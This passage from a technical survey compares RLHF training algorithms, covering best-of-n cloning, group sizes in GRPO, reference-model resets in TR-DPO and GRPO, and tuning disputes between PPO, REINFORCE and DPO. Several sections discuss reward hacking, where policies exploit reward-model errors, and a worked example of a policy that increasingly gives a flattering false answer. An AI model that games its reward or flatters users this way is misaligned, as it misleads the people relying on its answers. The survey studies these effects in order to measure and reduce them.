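Raising $n$ therefore acts like lowering β, in that the average reward goes up and the policy moves further from the reference. In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy gave the overrated, flattering answer 1% of the time. Best-of-n returns that answer whenever it appears among the candidates. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 4% at $n = 4$, 15% at $n = 16$ and 47% at $n = 64$. An $n$ of about 18 matches the 17% that the exact solution gave at β = 0.1, and an $n$ of about 160 matches the 80% at β = 0.05.

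In best-of-n cloning, the number of rounds also matters. If the policy learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly, a second round would pick the best of $n$ responses that were each already the best of $n$, which is equivalent to picking the best of $n^2$ from the original policy. Two rounds at $n = 4$ would then optimise the reward as strongly as one round at $n = 16$. A study that compares best-of-n cloning with PPO at a single $n$ has in effect fixed the regularisation weight of best-of-n cloning.

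### Two ways to spend 512 responses

A training step with 512 responses could use 128 prompts with 4 responses each, or 16 prompts with 32 each. Both take about the same compute to generate if the responses are equally long. The table shows how many groups would contain both passing and failing responses, and the total number of responses in those groups, if every prompt had the same success rate.

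| Success rate | 128 prompts × 4 | 16 prompts × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112 groups, 448 responses | 16 groups, 512 responses |
| 90% or 10% | 44 groups, 176 responses | 15 groups, 494 responses |
| 99% or 1% | 5 groups, 20 responses | 4 groups, 141 responses |

The small groups train the policy on more prompts per step, while the large groups waste fewer responses and estimate each prompt's update more precisely. Using 128 prompts per step also covers the dataset in an eighth as many steps, so one epoch requires an eighth as many responses.

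An intermediate number of samples per prompt seems best when the sampling budget is fixed. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) fixed the budget at 1,024 responses and varied the number of samples per prompt, $G$, from 4 to 128. At most of the training steps examined, GRPO's test accuracy rose and then fell as $G$ increased.

The split can also determine whether a new algorithm appears to help. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) introduces a robot-training method that learns from groups the baseline discards, those in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. With 512 attempts per update, its lead over the baseline was largest at $G = 8$, smaller at $G = 16$ and almost gone at $G = 32$. This fits the formula, because the baseline discards less data when groups are larger.

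Other rankings are more stable. *R³L* (2026), whose method reflects on failed attempts and then retries them, reports a lead over GRPO on all five benchmarks at group sizes of 4, 8 and 16. But at the same nominal group size, the method can generate up to twice as many responses as GRPO, so the result doesn't establish a lead when both generate the same number.

### Equal steps, equal responses and equal time

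Suppose algorithm A generates 4 responses per prompt and algorithm B generates 16, both with 32 prompts per step. B's steps take only twice as long because the hardware generates many responses in parallel. The accuracies below are invented.

| What the comparison holds equal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 58% after 100 steps | 62% after 100 steps |
| Time | 61% after 200 steps | 62% after 100 steps |
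| Responses | 64% after 400 steps | 62% after 100 steps |

B wins by 4 points at equal steps and by 1 at equal time, but loses by 2 at equal responses.

Comparing runs at a fixed number of steps favours large groups, and even then the gains can be small. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports GRPO's peak accuracy on seven mathematics tests at a fixed number of steps. Going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt raised the average from 56.0% to 59.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 49.3% to 49.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model. *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions using search, found that cutting the group size from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, while increasing it to eight added 0.1 points and took 46% more computing time.

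The size of the gain also depends on the measure. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raised the group size from 4 to 16 over 8,000 updates, using one seed. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.4 points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 1.9 points. None of these three experiments tests whether using the extra responses for more training steps would have helped more.

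Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing*, point out that an update has to wait for the slowest response in a group, and a larger group is more likely to include a very long one. They reduce the group size during training when response lengths vary a lot. An algorithm that makes responses longer or more variable may therefore do worse in a comparison at equal training time than in one at an equal number of responses, and the difference depends on the hardware and software.

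### Are two responses enough?

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, four responses per prompt clearly beat two, but eight were only marginally better than four. The smaller groups gave noisier updates and moved the policy further from the reference. The larger groups also took more compute per step, and some of their advantage may come from the extra data.

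DAPO also did better with larger groups. It normally has no KL penalty, and without one it did poorly at $G = 2$, with large gradients and short answers. In Lian's final comparison, DAPO without its resampling step beat GRPO on grade-school mathematics by 53.3% to 50.8%. A comparison at $G = 2$ could well have gone the other way, because GRPO's KL penalty limits the damage from noisy updates. Resampling added over 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy, despite the speed-up in Bay and Yearick's simulation. That simulation gave each prompt its own parameter, so learning on one prompt could not interfere with another.

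Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO mainly depends on a contrast between good and bad responses, which two responses can provide. They trained three models on mathematics and report that GRPO with two responses per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. In the published accuracies, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the two-response runs improved about 94% as much as the 16-response runs, and 85% as much for the model that started strongest. The 16-response runs scored higher in 19 of the 25 combinations of model, training data and test. The larger groups had a small advantage, but the two-response runs still did very well with an eighth of the responses.

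Wu and colleagues also changed more than the group size:

| | Two responses | Sixteen responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per batch | 256 | 32 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Passes through the prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Total responses | 150,000 | 1.2 million |

This explains much of the apparent conflict with Lian, who mentions adding prompts to offset the noise of small groups but does not report doing so. The models and tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues' result supports using two responses with many prompts per batch and a suitable learning rate, not the broader claim that the number of responses doesn't matter.

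Small groups are most likely to fall behind on hard problems. Wu and colleagues argue that, for the same total number of responses, many small groups are at least as likely to find a correct answer as a few large ones, provided the policy doesn't get worse. But their main experiment held the number of epochs equal instead. Over ten epochs, a problem with a 1% success rate gets 20 attempts in the two-response run and 160 in the 16-response run. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one success would be 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

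### The best group size depends on the budget

In the most extensive study of this trade-off, *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the number of prompts per batch, responses per prompt and training steps. The product of these three numbers is the total number of responses. Runs with few responses per prompt improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more improved more slowly at first but ended higher. The best number of responses per prompt therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. With 32 prompts per batch, that limit was about 512 on problems the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and lower on harder ones.

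Smaller groups worked better on the harder problems because larger groups used many responses on problems the model still could not solve. The best group size depended on the measure too. On hard problems, larger groups were better for solving a problem at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups were better for solving it all four times. On the easier problems, this pattern was reversed.

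Cheng and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, whose two-response runs were short. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test groups of two, since their smallest group had eight responses. They also raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of responses per step, because they found that this worked better than a constant rate. A sweep of group size at one learning rate could therefore make large groups look worse than they are.

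The total number of responses per update can also change whether PPO or GRPO performs better. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, three seeds and batches of 4 to 4,096 responses. PPO generally did better with small batches. With about 1,000 responses or more, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's predictions and matched the two that relied on them less.

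Their explanation is that the critic makes each update less noisy but also introduces systematic errors, and a larger batch averages out only the noise. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true gradient as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 256 responses, PPO's gradient is closer to the true direction, by 0.60 to 0.45. With 4,096, GRPO's is closer, by 0.90 to 0.78. The two cross at about 1,200.

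Every mathematics run had 800 updates, so the larger batches used much more compute. When Wei and colleagues accounted for training compute, the critic was worth its extra compute at small budgets, and GRPO used less compute once the two performed equally well. The crossover may also depend on tuning. They list one learning rate for the policy, $10^{-6}$, for batches that differ in size by a factor of about 1,000. The best rate may change differently for each algorithm as the batch grows.

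## How often the target or reference model is updated

Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn to predict future reward partly from a frozen copy of themselves, called the target network. Spangher and colleagues had to choose how often to update this copy in their benchmark. DPO, IPO and GRPO involve a similar choice for the reference policy, and how often it is updated also changes how much a given β restrains the policy being trained.

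### Learning from a frozen copy

DQN moves its estimate for the text $s$ towards the target $y = r + \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the text one token later. The target for a given example stays the same until $Q_{\text{target}}$ is next updated.

Suppose $y$ is 1 point above the network's estimate for $s$. The texts $s$ and $s'$ differ by one token, so an update that raises the estimate for $s$ by 1 might raise the estimate for $s'$ by 0.9. If training refreshes the copy at every step, the target rises almost as fast as the estimate for $s$, which has to climb 10 points to catch up. If the original gap was a mistake, it has then grown tenfold. With a frozen copy, the estimate climbs 1 point and stops, which leaves time for other examples to correct the mistake. But if updates raise the estimate for $s'$ more than the estimate for $s$, the estimate for $s$ never catches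 up, and freezing the copy only slows the growth of both estimates.

Refreshing the target network too rarely makes the network being trained learn from stale values. In RLHF the main reward usually arrives at the end of the response, and each refresh moves its effect back by one token. If a network learned each position separately, the reward for a 100-token answer would need 99 refreshes to affect the first token. That is 9,900 steps with a refresh every 100 steps, and 99,000 with a refresh every 1,000. Real networks share weights across positions, which speeds this up.

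Target networks can use hard updates, which copy all the weights, or soft ones, which blend in a fraction $\alpha$ at every step. *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kobayashi and Ilboudo, 2020) describes how a small $\alpha$ filters out noisy changes but slows learning. Its method copies less from any part of the network that has just changed unusually.

### Why k rounds divide β by k

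The reference policy holds the trained policy back, and refreshing it loosens the hold. (PPO's $\pi_{\text{old}}$ also moves, but it is a separate copy.) Suppose training runs in rounds, each round reaches its exact optimum, and the result becomes the reference for the next round. The first two rounds give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r}{\beta}\right)$$

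and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\right)$$

After k rounds of updating the reference, the result is the same as the solution for a fixed reference with weight $\beta/k$. In the earlier two-response example, one round at β = 0.5 raises the share of flattering false answers from 1% to 1.8%. Five rounds raise it to 17% (equivalent to β = 0.1), and ten raise it to 80% (equivalent to β = 0.05). An algorithm that updates its reference is therefore less regularised than one with a fixed reference at the same β.

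Losses on stored response pairs behave similarly. At β = 0.01, IPO stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches 50. Updating the reference model at that point resets the measured gap to zero, so training can widen the total gap to 100.

In practice, training rounds often end well before the policy reaches the round's optimum. If the learning rate and number of steps already limit how far the policy moves, resetting the reference model increases that distance by less than $\beta/k$ suggests.

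### TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO

Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) added reference updates to DPO, IPO and KTO, and called the trust-region (TR) variants TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. They tried soft updates with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and hard updates every 32 to 1,024 steps, mainly on Pythia-2.8B. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of the fixed-reference version on 500 test prompts. For TR-DPO, soft updates with $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.6 and hard updates every 512 steps did well on both datasets, Anthropic-HH (helpful and harmless dialogue) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

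They then used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$ for all three methods and for larger models. The table gives wins minus losses against the fixed-reference version, in percentage points. Each margin has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of prompts alone.

| | HH, 2.8B | HH, 6.9B | HH, 12B | TL;DR, 2.8B | TL;DR, 6.9B | TL;DR, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, soft | +10.0 | −5.6 | +4.0 | +4.6 | −7.8 | −1.2 |
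| TR-DPO, hard | +3.0 | +2.2 | +5.2 | +5.4 | +8.4 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO, soft | +8.8 | +1.2 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| TR-IPO, hard | +13.2 | +2.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +14.3 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO, soft | +3.0 | −0.4 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | +6.8 | −2.0 | +8.8 | +6.4 | +15.0 | +16.6 |

The larger models are the better test because these settings came from a sweep on the 2.8B model. On the larger models, hard updates won 9 of 12 comparisons and soft updates won 5 of 12.

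The full sweep on Anthropic-HH shows how narrow the range of good update settings can be. TR-KTO beat KTO by 37.4% to 34.4% at $\alpha = 0.6$, but lost by 75.2% to 14.0% at 0.7. TR-DPO lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% with a hard update every 64 steps. A study that tried only the two losing settings, which are close to good ones, would have rejected both methods.

On Llama-3-8B, the best values were quite different. The scores below are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the model trained from a base model.

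| | Fixed reference | Soft, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Hard, every 32 steps | Best in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 29.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 |

DPO beats IPO by almost 4 points with a fixed reference but trails it by about 2 with soft updates. The shared settings suit DPO and IPO much better than KTO, which did best at $\alpha = 0.6$ or with a hard update every 256 steps.

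### What 512 steps means on each dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128, so we can use their published dataset sizes to calculate how many times each run refreshed the reference model.

| Dataset | Steps in the run | Refreshes at $\tau = 512$ | Refreshes at $\tau = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 1,256 | 2 | 39 |
| TL;DR | 573 | 1 | 17 |
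| UltraFeedback, used for Llama-3 | 478 | 0 | 14 |

An interval of 512 would have had no effect on the Llama-3 runs, so the best value there had to be smaller. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that large intervals may not suit smaller datasets. Reporting the number of refreshes, or the interval as a share of the run, would make the setting easier to transfer.

The TL;DR results are harder to explain. If the published sizes and schedule apply to these runs, the only refresh comes with 61 steps left, when the learning rate has nearly finished its linear decay. If it decays to zero, those steps account for little more than 1% of the learning rate summed over the run. Yet the three largest margins in the first table, 14 to 17 points, all come from hard updates on TL;DR, and it's hard to see how one late refresh could have made that much difference. Retraining the fixed-reference models with new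 seeds would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

With soft updates, the reference is a weighted average of past policies, and its average age is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps. At the recommended $\alpha = 0.6$, the reference is on average 0.67 steps behind the policy, compared with about 256 steps for a hard update every 512 steps. Because the lag with soft updates is so short, DPO's implicit rewards should stay close to zero and every pair should keep nearly its full weight, whatever the value of β.

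That inference doesn't fit all the evidence. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the model repeated words at β = 0.01, a problem Gorbatovski and colleagues do not report at higher β, so β still mattered. On Llama-3, TR-DPO scored 17.2 with $\alpha = 0.1$, which puts the reference nine steps behind the model, but 26.4 with a hard update every 16 steps, which puts it about as far behind on average. Rounding is one possible cause of the gap, since a reference stored at low precision can lose very small blended changes, but this is a guess.

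### Were the baselines tuned as well?

In the published Anthropic-HH sweep, each TR method had 13 update settings, eight soft and five hard, while the fixed-reference version had one configuration. Gorbatovski and colleagues had chosen β by looking at several values, but the head-to-head tests used the same β for both versions (0.05 for DPO and TR-DPO). With two refreshes, and therefore three rounds, TR-DPO's effective β could have been as low as 0.017 under the $\beta/k$ rule. The head-to-head results alone can't separate the benefit of a moving reference from the benefit of weaker regularisation.

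On Llama-3, the fixed-reference scores came from Meng and colleagues, who had tuned each method's learning rate and searched up to 12 configurations for DPO. The TR methods again had 13 update settings each, and the settings chosen for DPO and IPO were the ones that scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 itself. With a standard error of 0.8, picking the highest of 13 noisy scores should add only about a point, far less than the gains of 9 to 15 points. The gains on Arena-Hard, another chat test, were smaller, at 4 to 5 points for DPO and 2 to 3 for IPO.

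Gorbatovski and colleagues answer the objection about regularisation by comparing the methods at equal KL divergence. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH at several values of β, and GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, the fixed and moving references gave similar scores. As KL grew, the fixed-reference models began to deteriorate at a lower KL than the moving-reference (TR) models, which reached a higher peak. DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 had moved equally far from the SFT model, as would be expected with three rounds of hard updates, but TR-DPO scored higher.

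This is good evidence that lowering DPO's β would not have been enough in this setting. However, it covers only one model and one dataset, and the values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$ had already done well on the same quality scores.

The proposed explanation is that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the stored pairs. As DPO separates two responses, its loss flattens, so a run that has started lowering the probability of both may not recover easily. Refreshing the reference model returns each pair to its full weight. Consistent with this, TR-DPO gave both stored responses higher probability than DPO did at equal KL.

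A later test found almost no benefit from TR-DPO. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models on TL;DR, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the preferences. The same gold model compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries.

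| Win rate (%) | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

TR-DPO won on two models and lost on two, by less than 2 points each time. Resetting the reference model during GRPO raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points on three of the four models.

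### Resets during reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* had already described resetting the reference model for GRPO. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets in long training runs because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, until it dominates the loss and the policy hardly changes. The method also clears the optimiser's running averages at each reset, so a comparison with a fixed-reference run would test both changes at once.

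If resets helped only by weakening the penalty, a lower β would work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1B and searched a separate range of β for each method. They tried six values from 0.03 to 0.08 for ordinary GRPO and five from 0.2 to 0.4 for GRPO with resets every 200 steps. The ranges don't overlap, so any shared β would have been outside the range searched for at least one method.

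Under the $\beta/k$ rule, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the gold model scored the summaries from the run with resets much higher. No fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ while keeping the original reference helped but still fell short.

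Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the late part of each round, when the reward has leveled off, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles where small changes to its weights matter less. In their runs, the reward model was more accurate there. Longer rounds generally gave better results but needed many more steps. A comparison that stopped after 200 steps would have ended before the first reset could help.

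The benefit of resetting the reference model did not extend to their instruction-following tests on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. On three sizes of Qwen2.5, training scored 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 with a fixed reference and 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 with resets. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, including the SFT model and the reward model, resets scored higher in one of three runs.

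Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a different explanation that doesn't require reward model errors. They prove that REINFORCE with a fixed reference can make the best response extremely rare while average reward is still rising, because probability moves to responses that are good but not the best. The policy then takes a very long time to find the best response again because it almost never samples it. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also weak enough to let the best response become this rare. If the reference is reset between rounds, each round can use a strong penalty and take a small, safe step.

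In their analysis, if every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall from the best possible reward after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{k}\,\log C$$

where $C$ measures how many samples the starting model needs, on average, to produce a best response. Halving β and doubling the number of rounds improve this bound equally, but the stronger penalty makes each round easier to solve. Their full guarantees cover a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features, so they do not settle how large language models behave.

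The theory also requires each round to get close to its optimum, because errors build up across rounds. Huang and colleagues point out that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. They suggest tuning the clipping range, the number of steps per round and the batch size together with β. A sweep over the reset interval alone changes both the number of rounds and how close each one gets to its optimum, so an interval that does poorly at one β may do well at another.

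Few published ablations separate these effects. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, reports that performance drops substantially when resets and the KL penalty are removed together, so the drop could come from losing either one.

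## When one algorithm is a special case of another

TR-DPO becomes ordinary DPO when α, the fraction of the policy that each soft update blends into the reference, is zero. A search over TR-DPO's settings that includes α = 0 therefore can't do worse than DPO, except by chance. If TR-DPO loses by a clear margin, the search missed that setting. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) developed this argument for optimisers, and it applies to several disputes about RLHF algorithms.

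### The inclusion argument

Suppose every configuration $c$ of algorithm A has a matching configuration of algorithm B that trains the model in exactly the same way. If B's search space $C_B$ contains a match for everything in A's search space $C_A$, then

$$\max_{c\,\in\, C_B}\mu_B(c)\;\ge\;\max_{c\,\in\, C_A}\mu_A(c)$$

because B has all of A's options and perhaps some better ones. If a study nevertheless finds A ahead of B by more than the noise, B's search either excluded the matching configuration or failed to find it.

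Choi and colleagues also count one algorithm as a special case of another when the match is approximate but becomes exact as a setting grows without limit. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$. If ε is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number, and with a learning rate raised in proportion to ε, it closely matches gradient descent with momentum. The usual ε of $10^{-8}$ is too small for this.

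Choi and colleagues repeated some of the experiments in which two earlier papers had found that Adam did worse than simpler optimisers. On an image classifier, they reproduced Adam's higher test error when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. On a language model trained on *War and Peace*, plain gradient descent was slightly ahead of momentum and Adam when they tuned only the learning rate, but behind both when they tuned all the hyperparameters. In their own experiments on four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

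The guarantee applies only to the score that the search maximises. Suppose a researcher tunes by reward-model score and then reports win rate as scored by a judge. The search might find a configuration of the more general algorithm that exploits the reward model's errors more thoroughly, giving it a higher reward but a lower win rate.

### The cost of extra settings

A general algorithm can still be the worse choice for someone with a small tuning budget. Suppose algorithm A has three learning rates to try, and B has the same three plus an extra setting with three values, one of which makes B identical to A. Three trials are enough to test every configuration of A, but three random trials of B's nine configurations have only a one-in-three chance of including A's best one.

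A researcher who knows how the algorithms are related can save trials by trying A's three configurations first and counting them as trials of B. The extra setting then adds only the trials spent exploring it. But this requires knowing which values of B's settings turn it into A, and the default values may be far from them.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that extra settings can make tuning take more compute. They gave each optimiser 10, 50 or 100 successful trials, depending on the task, and found that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But these counts exclude the wider searches they had already run to find good ranges. The inclusion argument shows which algorithm is better when both are perfectly tuned, but not which is better at default settings or after five trials.

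### RePO as the limit of SimPO

As β grows, SimPO approaches RePO, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, introduced as a simpler alternative. Let $\Delta$ again be the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and let $m = \gamma/\beta$. Dividing SimPO's loss by β and letting β grow with $m$ fixed gives

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-m)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\max(0,\;m-\Delta)$$

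The right-hand side is RePO's loss. Its gradient gives equal weight to all pairs with a gap below the margin and no weight to those with a gap above it. In SimPO's gradient, a pair's weight instead falls gradually as its gap grows. The table gives SimPO's weights for $m = 0.4$, leaving out the overall factor of β, which AdamW mostly cancels.

| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
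| SimPO, β = 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| SimPO, β = 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RePO | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues used SimPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with a fixed margin and β set to 1, 3, 5 or 10. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose with β and levelled off towards 10. RePO did about as well as SimPO at large β, as expected from RePO being the limit of SimPO as β grows.

In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, though, RePO beat SimPO in all four settings, by 0.2 to 2.9 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. SimPO with a large enough β and the same margin would train almost identically, so these leads come from either chance or how SimPO was tuned. The case for RePO is that it has one less hyperparameter to tune. They report that a fixed margin of 0.5 roughly matches SimPO on three models, which would help someone who can do only one run. With more runs, the margin is still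 worth tuning, because RePO's scores depend heavily on it.

Applying the same cut-off to DPO raises its score from 48.2 to 50.3 on Llama and from 70.4 to 73.8 on Gemma. The inclusion argument does not apply here, because ordinary DPO has no margin and increasing its β can only produce a cut-off at zero. The modified version can have a cut-off elsewhere, so its higher score could be a real improvement.

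### λ and the path from PPO to REINFORCE

Let $V(s_t)$ be the future reward that PPO's critic predicts after the partial response $s_t$. Once the policy has added another token, the error in the prediction is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token, including the KL penalty. PPO estimates the token's advantage by adding up this error and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

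$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The formula leaves out discounting, as RLHF usually does. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the immediate error, so PPO judges a token largely by how much it changes the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel:

$$\hat A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots) - V(s_t)$$

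The advantage is now the reward actually received minus the reward the critic expected.

A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic. At λ = 0.95, the reward model's final score has a direct weight of 60% for a token 10 places before the end, 8% at 50 places and 0.6% at 100 places. Updates for tokens early in a long answer therefore depend mostly on the critic's predictions, including its mistakes.

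PPO becomes a form of REINFORCE when λ is 1 and it makes one update per batch. With a single update, the policy still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ when PPO computes the gradient, so the probability ratio $\rho_t$ is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient is $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$. With several updates per batch, PPO reduces to this form only if the ratio and the clipping are also removed.

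Ahmadian and colleagues call the result vanilla policy gradient. Unlike their REINFORCE, it uses the critic as its baseline and credits each token only with the rewards that come after it. The inclusion argument therefore covers vanilla policy gradient, but it covers their REINFORCE and RLOO only if PPO's search space allows replacing the critic with the baselines those algorithms use.

### A 20-point gap between two versions of PPO

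Ahmadian and colleagues argued in early 2024 that RLHF doesn't need PPO's complications, because the SFT model is already good and training changes it slowly. They tested λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on Llama-7B with Anthropic-HH, and the reward rose with each increase. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

They then compared the algorithms on 1,000 test prompts, with GPT-4 choosing between each model's answer and a reference answer. These are some of the win rates:

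| | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

On Llama, vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 20 points. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with particular settings, so a PPO search that included those settings would have found a model at least as good, apart from noise. The gap therefore measures the effect of the settings, and given the clipping result, λ is the most likely cause.

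The PPO run on Llama may also have gone wrong. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 104.4 for DPO, and the judge had to pick the more helpful answer. Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO, vanilla policy gradient, RLOO and RAFT, and also $2\times10^{-5}$ for the last two. They chose $10^{-6}$, the lowest value tried, for all four methods, so a lower rate might have suited some of them better.

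The results also favour simplicity less than the comparison with PPO suggests. DPO beat REINFORCE on both HH models, by 1 point on Pythia and almost 7 on Llama. RLOO beat DPO everywhere, but RLOO learned from several responses per prompt.

### The changes that improved PPO on code

A few months later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about PPO. They started with PPO in batches of 64, then in turn rescaled the advantages in each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one, increased the batch size, and replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy. The table gives the share of problems solved within 5 attempts on the easiest part of APPS, a programming test, and within 1,000 attempts on the harder CodeContest. The final column gives the score on HH dialogue from a reward model not used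 in training.

| | APPS, introductory | CodeContest | HH reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving-average reference | 44.4% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

On APPS, the first version of PPO scored 21 points below the SFT model, and the last scored 6 points above it. Someone who tested only the first version would have concluded that PPO makes code models worse. On dialogue, the same changes made little difference, and even the first version beat DPO's 0.611. The code experiments used a 34-billion-parameter model and the dialogue experiments a 7-billion-parameter one, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

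Xu and colleagues fixed λ at 1, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues had found best. Xu's successful PPO was therefore closer to vanilla policy gradient than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Ahmadian's paper recommends replacing PPO and Xu's recommends tuning it, but both methods use advantages based on the full reward.

Xu and colleagues ran a much smaller hyperparameter search for DPO. They used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and β = 0.1, tuned only the batch size for their main results, and varied β in a separate experiment. On CodeContest, with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, the SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model 0.0%. The DPO model produced a lot of meaningless code.

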